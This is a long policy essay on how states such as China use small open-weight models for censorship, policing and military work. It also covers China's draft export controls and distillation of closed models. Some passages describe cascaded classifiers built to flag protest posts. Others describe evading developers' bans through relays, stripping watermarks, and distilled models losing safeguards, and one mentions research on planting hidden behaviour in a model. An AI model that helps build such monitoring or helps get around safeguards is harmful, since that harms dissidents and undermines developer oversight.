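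Speech recognition is also older than chatbots. The Chinese company iFlyTek, which now supplies police, courts and prisons, began in 1999 with voice recognition. A state without such a company can download Whisper, a transcription model that OpenAI published in 2022. Its largest version has about 1.5 billion weights and gets fewer than 3% of words wrong on clear recordings of English audiobooks. A tapped phone call in a regional dialect would be much harder to transcribe. Meta published a translation model, NLLB-200, also in 2022, in sizes from 600 million to 54 billion weights. It covers 200 languages, though its translations are worse for languages with little training text.

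Models that find names and places are smaller still. Google's BERT, a 2018 model with at most 340 million weights, scored about 93 out of 100 on a standard test using English news. The score is an F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's flags that are right) with recall (the share of the real cases that it flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Large language models now find names about as well as smaller models do, according to *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), so an agency gains little by using a large model for this task.

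Searching case files takes a general model only for the last step, writing an answer from the files found. Before that, search software can convert each file into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then fetch the files closest in meaning to a query. Open models that do this conversion often have under a billion weights.

The evidence for small models is weakest on video. Software can count cars without a language model, but describing a scene as "two men unload boxes from a van and then argue" takes a model that handles both images and text. On Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test, leading models' scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trail by about seven months. These results don't show that small models can do as well, and the test's 60 photographs are easier to interpret than hours of footage.

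### What a gaming computer can run

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a top gaming card that cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model that LG released in July 2025, scored 74% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024.

Small models have also improved without getting larger. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model from July 2024 with 8 billion weights, scored 26% on the same test, where guessing gives 25%. An 8-billion-weight model that DeepSeek distilled from its much larger R1 scored 61% in May 2025. A police force could therefore have switched to the better model without replacing its computer.

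Epoch AI warns that small models are especially likely to be tuned to benchmarks, and science questions are a poor guide to police work. LMArena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, gives a better hint of how well a model drafts text. In Epoch AI's data, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights from July 2025 had a rating of 1,382. GPT-4o had 1,343 when it came out in May 2024, and GPT-5 had 1,461. By the usual Elo formula, voters would prefer GPT-5's answer to the small model's about 61% of the time. The difference would matter less in an incident report than in open-ended writing, because the report follows a fixed form and an officer can correct it.

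### How well small models sort posts

The broadest recent test, *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (Hilbig, 2026), covers 34 political science tasks, such as judging whether a text is relevant to a topic, what position it takes and what event it describes. Hilbig ran five open-weight models of 14 to 31 billion weights on one laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory and compared them with four models that their developers host.

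The best local model, Gemma 4 31B from Google, had an average F1 of 0.648 (on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with 0.668 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.660 for GPT-5.5. When Hilbig picked the best local model and the best hosted model for each task, the hosted models led by 0.015 on average, and a local model matched or beat them on 9 of the 34 tasks. On the most complex tasks, those with many categories or several answers per text, the hosted models' lead grew to 0.05.

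The fastest local model processed 500 texts in about five minutes, or roughly 144,000 a day, while Gemma 4 31B took 29 minutes. Giving a model ten texts at once saved time but sometimes failed badly, and on one task Gemma 4 26B returned unusable answers for 72% of the texts. Some of the tasks came from public datasets, which may have been in the models' training data. None of the nine models had an average score above 0.67, so even the best hosted model would give an agency many wrong answers.

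Hilbig gave the models instructions but no further training. An agency with labelled examples can fine-tune a much smaller model. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) found that small fine-tuned models classified texts about political conflict better than general models 100 to 6,000 times their size. The general models had no training on the task, and several, such as Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash, were their developers' cheaper versions. But a more recent comparison in *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) had a similar result. At spotting anxiety in social media posts, a fine-tuned version of BERT with about 110 million weights scored 0.824. GPT-5.6-luna scored 0.806 without fine-tuning and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.846.

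In *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing*, Yadav, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to predict which English-language tweets from 2011 to 2020 Twitter had withheld in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia. Two models, each with a billion weights, scored about 93 out of 100 on F1. Without this training, GPT-4o got about 53% right and Llama 3.1 8B about 18%. F1 and percentage correct are different measures, but not different enough to explain such a gap. The small models had thousands of past decisions to learn from, while GPT-4o had to guess each country's rules. A censor can train a model on its own past decisions, which may help it more than using a better model.

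Agencies can also combine a small model with a larger one. In *Best of Both Worlds*, a small relative of BERT sorted survey answers and passed only those it was less than 50% confident about to GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Together the two models reached an F1 of 97.5%, at 4.4% of the cost of sending every answer to GPT-3.5. A state could use an open-weight model in place of GPT-3.5 and run the whole system on its own machines.

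### A monitoring tool that used Llama

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes what appears to be a real attempt to build such a system. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, whose users were promoting a tool called the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to their sales material, the tool read posts on X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, looked for calls to attend protests about human rights in China, and passed the results to Chinese authorities. OpenAI could not verify these claims.

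One user had asked ChatGPT to fix code for the tool. The model that appeared most often in the code was Llama 3.1 8B, run through Ollama, a free program for using models on one's own computer. This model scored 26% on GPQA Diamond and did badly at guessing which tweets Twitter had withheld. The tool's makers may have found it good enough, because recognising a call to join a demonstration is much easier than either test. They may also have been at an early stage, and OpenAI could not see whether anyone had put the code into use.

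The group used ChatGPT for other work, including debugging, writing sales pitches and translating screenshots of English documents, some of which announced Uyghur rights protests. OpenAI could end that help by closing the accounts, but it could not stop the group from running Llama. OpenAI knew about the tool only because the group had used ChatGPT to debug its code. A more careful team could have used an open-weight model for that too.

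### The leaked dataset

In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a dataset that a researcher had found on an unsecured server in China. The 300-gigabyte dataset held 133,000 items, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025). Each item paired a news article or other text with an instruction to a language model.

China Media Project (2025), which analysed a small part of the data, quotes the instruction's stated goal of filtering information "for use in public opinion monitoring services". The model had to put each article into one of 38 categories, including culture and sport. Military matters, social developments and current affairs had the highest priority. Social developments covered social problems and emergencies, and the entry for current affairs gave Taiwan's politics as an example.

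The instruction is to pick a topic, not to delete anything. When China Media Project gave it to Baidu's Ernie Bot with an article, the chatbot returned only a category. This is ordinary sorting, although 38 categories would put it among the complex tasks on which Hilbig's local models were about 0.05 behind. An agency could also have a large model label 100,000 articles once, then train a small classifier on those labels to sort the millions that follow.

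The China Media Project linked the server to Baidu but could not confirm whether the company had made the dataset or whether regulators had ordered it. The files show that somebody was preparing to automate this work to monitor public opinion, but not that a finished system was in use.

### Why China still employs human censors

AI now does much of China's online censorship, according to Ryan and colleagues. Baidu sells a moderation system that screens text, images and video, and clients can install it on their own servers. Tencent sells a similar service to smaller companies. A Chinese platform that needs a censorship model can therefore buy one without having to get around anyone's refusal.

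These systems still pass difficult cases to people. Ryan and colleagues examined 100 job advertisements from 2025 for content reviewers. Employers wanted "political acumen" and a feel for the news, and most often offered 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840). Reviewers also had to report mistakes and new slang so that engineers could improve the software. The advertisements show that companies with access to China's best models were still hiring reviewers, though not what share of posts people read. The companies apparently needed people for their political judgement, which larger models had not supplied either.

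### What Chinese police do with DeepSeek

Many Chinese police forces announced in 2025 that they had adopted DeepSeek. Ryan and colleagues report that Hangzhou added DeepSeek-R1 to its city management system in February, within weeks of the model's release. That month, police in Weiyuan County in Gansu province said their platform could analyse suspects' movements and the features of vehicles. The prison authority in Fujian said it was using DeepSeek to connect records about prisoners' backgrounds, communications and risk assessments. These are the agencies' own descriptions, made when adopting DeepSeek was fashionable and officials had good reason to look modern.

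*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) describes more modest use. Police were testing DeepSeek for combining case data, writing incident reports and advising officers on the street, but most of these projects were still pilots. Cheung and Lau add that local forces relied heavily on manpower and mostly used DeepSeek for drafting documents and other basic tasks. They cite a 2024 book that came out before the police took up DeepSeek, so it can support the claim about manpower but hardly the one about drafting. The claim about drafting does fit the pilots they describe.

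They also write that police were building DeepSeek into video surveillance to analyse faces, vehicles and crowds. DeepSeek's best-known models at the time, V3 and R1, accepted only text. Unless the police were using one of the company's lesser-known image models, separate software must have analysed the video and sent the results to DeepSeek as text.

The name "DeepSeek" also doesn't indicate how large a model the police had. The full R1 has 671 billion weights, but DeepSeek also published distilled versions small enough to run on a gaming computer. An announcement that mentions only the brand is therefore no evidence either way about whether a small model was enough.

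### False alarms

A model that does well on a test can still be wrong most of the time in use, because the posts an agency is looking for are rare. Suppose a platform carries 10 million posts a day and one in 1,000 calls for a protest. That makes 10,000 target posts. A model catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless posts. If *b* is the share of posts that are targets, *r* the share of targets caught and *f* the share of harmless posts flagged, then the share of flags that are right is

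*rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

| System | Target posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, *f* = 2% | 9,000 | 199,800 | 4.3% |
| One model, *f* = 1% | 9,000 | 99,900 | 8.3% |
| The first model, then a second that checks its flags | 8,100 | 9,990 | 44.8% |

With the first model, about 96% of the flags are wrong. Halving the false alarms hardly helps. For half its flags to be right, the model could wrongly flag only about one in 1,100 harmless posts. In the last row, a second model keeps 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones, which works only if the two models make different mistakes.

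Published scores can hide this problem. Up to about half of the tweets in Yadav and colleagues' dataset had been withheld somewhere, so a score of 93 on that data is weak evidence of how well a model would perform on a platform where one post in 1,000 is a target.

Whether the errors matter depends on what happens to flagged posts. If one person can check 1,000 posts in a shift, 209 people could review everything the first model flagged, while reading all 10 million posts would take 10,000 people. A censor that deleted every flagged post without review would remove 2% of harmless posts, and might well accept that. The errors matter much more to police who want to question the people who wrote the posts, since they would visit more than 20 innocent people for every real target.

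Some states tolerate high error rates. Early versions of the police software used in Xinjiang, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, wrongly labelled some people "high risk", according to Ryan and colleagues, yet police had orders to follow it without question. High error rates are a strong argument against such a system, but a state that doesn't mind harming innocent people can manage with a worse model.

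The second check would not need much hardware. At the speeds Hilbig measured, about 70 laptops could process all 10 million posts in a day with the fastest local model, and nine more could recheck the flagged posts with Gemma 4 31B. A small trained classifier would do the first stage even faster.

### Disguised language

*China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes what scholars call the "authoritarian data problem". The more a state represses speech, the fewer examples of open dissent it has for training its models. Citizens also invent puns, euphemisms and words that sound like the banned ones. Posts from foreign platforms only partly fill the gap, since people write differently where they don't have to hide their meaning. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, hopes that human invention will stay ahead of censorship.

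Small models seem to lose more performance when the obvious words are removed. *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* tested models on posts with telltale keywords deleted. The fine-tuned BERT's score fell from 0.824 to 0.694, while GPT-5.6-luna's fell from 0.806 to 0.720, leaving it ahead of BERT. Replacing words with puns is different from deleting them, but a classifier that has learned to look for certain words is probably easier to fool either way.

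The shortage of examples may be less serious than Law suggests. Yadav and colleagues had about 5,000 withheld tweets each for India and Russia, compared with more than 36,000 for each of the other countries, yet their billion-weight models still scored about 86 for those two. But new expressions can still spread before engineers retrain a model on them, and a few hours may be enough for that during a protest.

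### Minority languages

DeepSeek and most other commercial models from China handle Uyghur, Tibetan and Mongolian poorly, according to Ryan and colleagues, because companies see little profit in them. China has about 12 million Uyghurs, 6 million Tibetans and 6 million Mongolians, though not all of them read or speak their group's language. Censorship systems that rely on Chinese-language models therefore cannot filter many of these groups' posts, and some companies advertise for reviewers who read Uyghur or Tibetan.

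The Chinese state is funding work to close the gap. In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops models for Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean, partly to monitor public opinion. In June 2025 the authorities in Lhasa announced a project to promote Tibetan models, citing "long-term stability". Ryan and colleagues also name Zhang Huaping of the Beijing Institute of Technology, who earlier worked on minority-language processing that supported the crackdown in Xinjiang. He is evidently the ChatBIT paper's first author.

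This evidence doesn't show how well the new models work, but it suggests that a state can lack resources that no AI developer has withheld. A larger closed model might read Uyghur better, but the laboratory mainly needs Uyghur text and people who can label it. The Chinese state is better placed to get both than any foreign company.

### Linking evidence across files

Large models have their clearest advantage when an answer depends on several pieces of evidence. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a nickname in one chat, a debt in another and a delivery in a third all concern the same person, and the model must get five steps right. If errors are independent, a small model that gets each step right 90% of the time will get all five right 59% of the time, while a better model with 97% accuracy per step will do so 86% of the time. A difference in accuracy that hardly matters when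 sorting single posts can therefore matter much more in this kind of work.

Much linking doesn't require such reasoning. Ordinary database software can join records that share a phone number, identity number or number plate, and a state that requires real-name registration has many such records. In April 2025, prosecutors in Anhui province began using an AI system for theft, injury and traffic cases, which are mostly short and similar. It reportedly cut the time they spent reviewing a case by 50 to 70%. Police trying to uncover a network whose members use false names and borrowed phones can't rely on matching numbers, so they would have much more reason to want the best model available.

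## Whether states depend on the next release

A police force that only sorts posts can keep using the model it has, but one that wants to trace a network through false names and borrowed phones will want a better model. If closed developers refuse to help, it has to wait for someone to publish a better open-weight model, most likely a Chinese company as of late 2026. No single company can stop the supply of open-weight models, but the Chinese government could probably stop the release of the best ones, and in October 2026 it proposed rules that would make this easier.

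### From Llama to Qwen and Kimi

Until recently, governments that built on somebody else's weights mostly chose American ones. US companies made nearly two-thirds of the disclosed base models in the index of government-backed projects that Chavez helped compile, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. Llama was used 14 times, followed by models from the French company Mistral (7), Google's Gemma (6), Alibaba's Qwen (5) and OpenAI's Whisper (3).

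Llama then became a less certain source, since Meta would not publish Muse Spark in its current form. Before Meta added safeguards, the model had crossed Meta's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological capabilities. Mistral also lost ground. Poland's PLLuM, announced in February 2025, was the only new government model in the index that year to be based on Mistral. Several European projects, such as Switzerland's Apertus and Spain's ALIA, instead trained models from scratch. Most of these projects publish their weights, giving other states more models to download, but a national project with a modest budget is unlikely to match the leading companies' models.

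Qwen gained users over the same period. Only one project in the index used it before 2025. Four more adopted it in 2025, one in each quarter. Two of these were in Thailand, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Uganda. Even this supply is uncertain, because Alibaba has signalled that it may publish less.

Other Chinese companies could take its place. The Washington Times (2026) cites a think tank's count of at least seven Chinese developers of capable downloadable models. The largest release was Moonshot's Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly four times as many as GLM-5.2. Independent evaluators ranked it third among model families on several combined benchmarks, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, according to *China* (2026), a briefing from the risk consultancy AKE Group.

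Amazon, Google and Nvidia all publish weights, so Webster's claim that American companies keep even their trailing models closed is too strong. But the best American open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one in December 2026.

It is harder to say how much states rely on Chinese models. Lawfare reports that in late 2024 Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosted models, and in 2026 for about 61% of usage among the top models. The two figures may not be shares of the same total, and neither includes use by a ministry that runs a model on its own servers. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) write that wide adoption may change which countries rely on which, but they urge policymakers to look at real deployments first.

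### Why one publisher is enough

A state that is waiting for a better model needs only one company to publish it, so it loses little if Meta alone stops.

Suppose seven developers publish comparable open-weight models, and each has a 50% chance of stopping within two years. If they decide independently, the chance that all seven stop is 0.5^7, or about 0.8%. If each has an 80% chance of stopping, the chance that all seven stop is about 21%. In general, if *n* developers each stop independently with probability *p*, the supply of new models ends with probability *p*^*n*.

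Seven companies in one country are not independent, though. If there is also a probability *g* that their government orders all of them to stop, the total becomes

*g* + (1 − *g*)*p*^*n*

With *g* at 10% and *p* at 50%, the total is 10.7%, and the government accounts for more than nine-tenths of it. The numbers are invented, but they show why a state with seven suppliers in China should worry more about the Chinese government than about any one supplier. The companies also have commercial ties. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, is an investor in Moonshot.

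A company has several reasons to keep publishing weights when others stop. Webster points out that DeepSeek's release brought it attention, which helps a start-up find money and staff. Chinese companies are also short of chips, so they struggle to serve many users while training their next model, and publishing the weights lets others run the model on their own computers. A company that trails the leaders can't charge the highest prices for hosted access, so it gives up less revenue by publishing. And once most competitors have closed their models, a company that still publishes has less competition for customers that insist on having the weights.

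These reasons could weaken. A company that obtains more chips, or whose investors want revenue, may prefer to offer its best model only on its own servers and publish the weights of an older one. Users could still get weights, but those models would be further behind the best hosted ones.

A publisher in another country can also undo a government's restriction. Just Security says American strategy rests on the "deceptively simple" idea that the United States can stay ahead by controlling access to technology. That idea is hard to apply to open-weight models because a customer refused in one country can download a model from another. If Beijing had stopped all Chinese releases in early December 2026, a foreign ministry could still have fallen back on Amazon's Ergo.

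If the ministry changed models, it would have to fine-tune again and repeat its tests. A LoRA correction trained for one model doesn't fit another, because the grids of weights differ in size and function. But the ministry could reuse its training examples, which usually take the most staff time to prepare. The change would be harder if the new model handled the ministry's language poorly.

A halt to public releases would hurt China's own agencies much less. Beijing could forbid companies to publish weights abroad and still have them deliver the weights privately to a Chinese police force. So China, which adapted Llama in 2024, is now among the states least dependent on a foreign developer's next release. The most exposed states are those with neither a leading developer of their own nor a supplier that has promised to keep serving them.

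### Beijing's talks with developers

In July 2026, China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The most restrictive option was barring public release, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). AsiaOne reports that the talks also covered models the companies had not yet released.

Reuters revealed the talks nine days before Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness". Some observers took this as a promise that releases would continue. Webster disagreed because the same speech called for "security and controllability" and the phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 plan that predates large language models. He thought the government wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them.

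Webster doubts that Chinese officials fear dissidents with open-weight models, since people in China must pass identity checks to use large platforms, and running the strongest models at full capacity can take millions of dollars of hardware. He finds it more plausible that models good at hacking could become an unacceptable risk and push Beijing towards control.

The October 2026 proposals fit that guess. The commerce ministry said they were partly meant to prevent misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves.

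### The draft of 16 October

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. A draft revision would add 40 technologies, 14 to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted list, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times. Of the 40, 23 concern AI.

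How much the draft would affect a foreign state depends on how it obtains the model.

| How a foreign state gets a Chinese model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Uses it through a website, an app or a programming interface | Exempt, even if the model contains controlled technology |
| Downloads weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| Waits for a new open-weight release | The developer gets simplified licensing |
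| Has a model with restricted technology installed on its own servers | The developer needs a licence |
| Seeks core technology of a model trained on China's key sensitive data | Prohibited |

The third row matters most to a state that needs a better model. AsiaOne describes the licensing of open-source exports as "simplified", while ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) calls it "automatic". If a licence is automatic, the developer needs to do little more than file a form, but if the process is only simplified, an official can still refuse the licence.

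Much also depends on how officials would interpret the entries on hacking. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. General models such as GLM-5.3 can do both. If officials applied the entries only to specialised hacking tools, most releases would be unaffected, but a broader interpretation could stop the release of GLM-5.3's successor. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reads the draft as targeting the strongest general models, which are the ones a state would be waiting for.

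Since the day of the announcement, exporters have also had to register certain transfers of technology abroad while the ministries prepare the final catalogue. On 22 October, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and for licensing their models overseas. Registration may only mean notifying the ministry, although ChinaTechNews also calls it an "approval". Either way, the ministry now has a record of who is exporting what, which it would need if it later wanted to refuse a transfer.

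The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, and the ministries do not seem to have issued a final version by early December. The introduction to *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, which CNAS published in October, calls the draft a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open-weight models. The quick registration of two companies known for publishing weights suggests that the government was not trying to end releases that autumn. But the registration is weak evidence about what officials would do with a much more capable model, and news of it came from an account with reason to reassure foreign customers.

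### Why the draft favours hosted use

Under the draft, a foreign ministry could use a controlled Chinese model through a website but might not be able to get the weights. A state that fears being cut off, as customers of Fable 5 were in June 2026, wants the weights rather than website access.

These rules give new power to the ministries, which could stop Z.ai from publishing a model even if the company wanted to. Developers gain little power, since Z.ai could already decide not to publish.

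Those ministries could also be more selective than a company that publishes its weights. Suppose Beijing refuses a licence for public release but lets Moonshot install the model on servers in three friendly countries. Beijing could not recall those copies, but each country would have to ask again for the next version, and Beijing could attach conditions. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* cites a Chinese professor, Zhang Huibin, who says fairly openly that China's offer of such models as a "digital public good" comes with conditions. Zhang's academic article is not government policy. A recipient could also leak the weights, but installing models country by country would still give Beijing much finer control than a public download allows.

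### Training on a closed model's answers

A state doesn't always have to wait for the next release. It can take an open-weight model it already has and train it on a closed model's answers, a form of distillation. Baptista reported in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Reuters, 31 July 2026) that Chinese military researchers had trained local models on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The report drew on more than 80 papers and patents. Sunny Cheung, who had earlier reviewed the ChatBIT paper, analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters found about two dozen further cases.

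Probably well under 80 projects used American models. Engineers also use distillation simply to shrink a model, whoever made it. Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model so that it could run on a drone when communications were cut, and researchers at the Academy of Military Science shrank a target-recognition model for simulated naval operations. The full Reuters text, carried by MyJoyOnline, does not link either project to an American teacher model. Cheung (2026) writes in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* that most of the public-security work appears to distil Chinese models.

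The clearest military case comes from PLA Unit 96941. Its researchers wanted a model that could describe in plain words what software does, but they considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had GPT-3.5 summarise code, trained smaller models on the summaries, and planned to run them entirely inside military networks. They found no significant difference between a smaller model's summaries and GPT-3.5's in accuracy, completeness or concision. Reuters says they used GPT-3.5 on sensitive military code, but the training examples were presumably less sensitive than the code the finished model was meant to read, because sending secret code to OpenAI would have defeated the purpose.

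Reuters calls the unit a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. Based on the unit's number, Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which runs China's land-based missiles. The paper's result doesn't depend on which of them is right.

Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a small text classifier. They suggested that the classifier could help monitor social media and moderate content. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and told Reuters that it monitors for violations. The researchers needed Claude only to produce the examples, and could then sort posts without sending Anthropic anything.

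Both are research projects, and neither paper shows that an agency deployed the model. The papers may also understate what the same institutions can do now. Cheung notes that Chinese journals often publish one to two years after the experiments, so these papers mostly describe work with models from 2023 and 2024.

### What the student learns

A student model learns more from a teacher model's outputs when they include reasoning steps as well as answers. Suppose analysts want to know which of two ships left port first, and the reports give times in different time zones. The answer "the second ship" teaches a student very little. If the teacher's output also converts the times to the same zone and compares them, the student can imitate that method on other reports. Cheung says Chinese researchers want these reasoning steps because they are expensive to develop and are where American laboratories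 have their clearest lead.

The student doesn't get the teacher's weights or its full range of abilities. If the researchers ask the teacher only for code summaries, the student gets better at summarising code but may be no better at planning an operation. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the data company Sapien, told Reuters that distillation means "transferring selected capabilities" and does not bring independence from frontier AI.

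Distilled models may also lack the original model's safeguards. Anthropic warned of this, and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a similar warning from the White House. A distilled model cannot inherit the filters that a host runs alongside the original. It could learn to refuse from examples of refusals, but researchers can leave those out of the training data.

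Distillation helps a state much more with some tasks than with others. If Claude refuses to explain how to attack a power station, a student model has no useful answer to copy. But Claude will usually label ordinary posts by topic, and a censor can use those labels to train a classifier.

### What a closed developer can still do

Customers can get around a closed developer's bans and rate limits by using relays, which pass requests to an American model while hiding who sent them. SCSP, a US think tank concerned with technological competition, calls these relays "transfer stations" in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* and cautions that using one does not prove that a customer is distilling anything.

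Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of doing so. SCSP reports that Anthropic attributes more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to operators affiliated with Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. These are Anthropic's own counts. Moonshot has denied a separate claim by the Trump administration that it built Kimi K3 through distillation, and China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) called the American accusations groundless.

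The figures for Alibaba suggest why detection is difficult. The exchanges took place over 45 days through almost 25,000 accounts, or about 26 per account per day, which one busy programmer could send. No single account needed to look unusual, so Anthropic had to recognise that thousands of them belonged together.

A military laboratory may need far less. At the same rate, a single account could collect 1,000 answers in about 40 days, and that many have sometimes been enough. A developer is therefore much more likely to notice a company copying a broad set of abilities than a team making one classifier.

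Developers can also make their models' answers less useful for training other models. They can show a summary of the model's reasoning instead of every step, although this makes the work harder for ordinary users to check. They can also watermark the answers by giving the model a slight statistical preference for certain words, which readers won't notice. A model trained on enough watermarked text can pick up the same preference, which gives the developer evidence of copying. But Cheung describes PLA-linked research on removing watermarks while keeping what the trained model has learned, and a developer cannot test a model that never leaves a military network.

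Cheung also cites a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as an attempt to conceal a model's origins. The paper's title and his note suggest it is instead about planting hidden behaviour in a model that several parties train together, so it is poor evidence that researchers are hiding distillation from American companies.

The law offers developers only a little more protection. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its outputs to build competing models. Han Shuo, a scholar at Xiangtan University, considers such clauses practically unenforceable, because copyright protects how something is expressed and distillation copies what a model can do. Han proposes that China let companies distil foreign models for a fixed fee, whether or not the foreign developer agrees. American developers can ask the US government for help. *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to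 US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) records that on 8 September 2026 three US security agencies issued advice on defending against distillation. US officials had already threatened sanctions in July.

These measures could slow the next open-weight release if Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation. CNAS (2026) argues that distillation saves them scarce computing power and helps them follow American laboratories faster. But SCSP acknowledges that the benchmarks cannot distinguish what these developers copied from what they worked out themselves, and Cheung judges distillation important but "not decisive".

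Cheung cites a test in which researchers got Qwen-Max to identify itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 to say that OpenAI had created it. This does not prove that the models' developers trained them on answers taken directly from Claude or ChatGPT, because both models could have learned to say this from chatbot conversations that people had posted online.

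## The Chinese military's move to domestic models

PLA purchasing offices were asking suppliers for Chinese models, most often DeepSeek's, while some PLA researchers were training small models on ChatGPT's answers. By 2026 the offices had named models from at least six Chinese developers in their notices. An American company's refusal therefore matters less to the PLA than it did when researchers built ChatBIT on Llama. A Chinese developer would find it hard to refuse the PLA, and none is publicly known to have tried.

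Most of the evidence comes from procurement notices, in which a unit describes what it wants to buy and invites companies to bid. The notices seldom show what the unit received.

### Before DeepSeek

In 2024, military engineers drew on both American and Chinese models. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), Recorded Future's study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence, lists several patent applications from that year. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology proposed processing satellite images with small Llama models. In December, the information research centre of the Academy of Military Science (AMS) applied for a patent on turning English-language websites into Chinese news briefs. The application mentions Llama, BLOOM and three Chinese model families. Its first named inventor was Geng Guotong, a co-author of the ChatBIT paper. Meta had publicly objected to ChatBIT six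 weeks before the filing, though Geng's team may have drafted the application before Meta objected.

Other engineers had already chosen a Chinese base model. In October 2024, a research academy of the arms maker NORINCO applied for a patent on a "military LLM" (large language model) made by fine-tuning ChatGLM. The ChatGLM models come from Tsinghua University and Zhipu, the company that publishes GLM-5.2 under the name Z.ai. The academy's engineers proposed to turn reports from public sources, human agents, intercepted signals, satellite images and studies of foreign weapons into nine datasets. From these they would build two more, one for fine-tuning the model and one, updated in real time, for giving it current information when it answered. A patent can cover a system that nobody has built, and Haver warns that people who develop such tools have reason to exaggerate how well they work.

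In a notice that month, a PLA buyer also requested Zhipu's GLM models for a military office network, where staff could adapt them. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the notice, which two US House committees cited in a joint report. The notice predates Reuters's November 2024 report on ChatBIT, so Meta's objection cannot have started the move to Chinese models. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and the first PLA notices to name the company appeared that February.

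### What the buyers wanted

Many of the requests are for office work. McFaul and Bresnick report that in August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek system that could translate, extract key facts, answer questions, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another buyer made a request that a civilian hospital might also make. According to IANS, the buyer wanted DeepSeek or Qwen to draft medical records, check their quality and help doctors make decisions.

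Other requests are plainly military. McFaul and Bresnick found one for a DeepSeek system to command groups of unmanned vehicles, and another for a model to use with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems. In January 2026, the PLA sought servers for a command system on which engineers could work with Qwen and DeepSeek. In May, a buyer consulted suppliers about a project that had to run DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models on an internal network with no internet connection. Staff would use the models to write software and build AI agents.

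Researchers have made bolder claims than buyers. In October 2025, The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters review of hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records. A team at Xi'an Technological University said its DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. That is more than 200 scenarios a second, so ordinary simulation software presumably did most of the scoring. Reuters could not verify the claim or establish whether all the products in the documents had been built, though in February NORINCO had unveiled a self-driving support vehicle said to use DeepSeek.

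### Why the counts differ

Researchers have reported totals from a dozen to more than 9,000, mostly because they counted different things. The largest total is from *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), which covers everything from language models to virtual-reality equipment.

| Source | Period | What the count covers | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probasco and colleagues | January 2023 to December 2024 | PLA notices for any AI-related goods or services | More than 9,000 |
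| Haver | February to late May 2025 | Mentions of DeepSeek by the PLA and arms industry, including repeats of the same document | More than 150 |
| Cheung and Lau | About April to October 2025 | Separate PLA documents asking for tools built on DeepSeek | Dozens |
| Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post | January to October 2025 | PLA tenders naming DeepSeek that reporters saw themselves | 12 |

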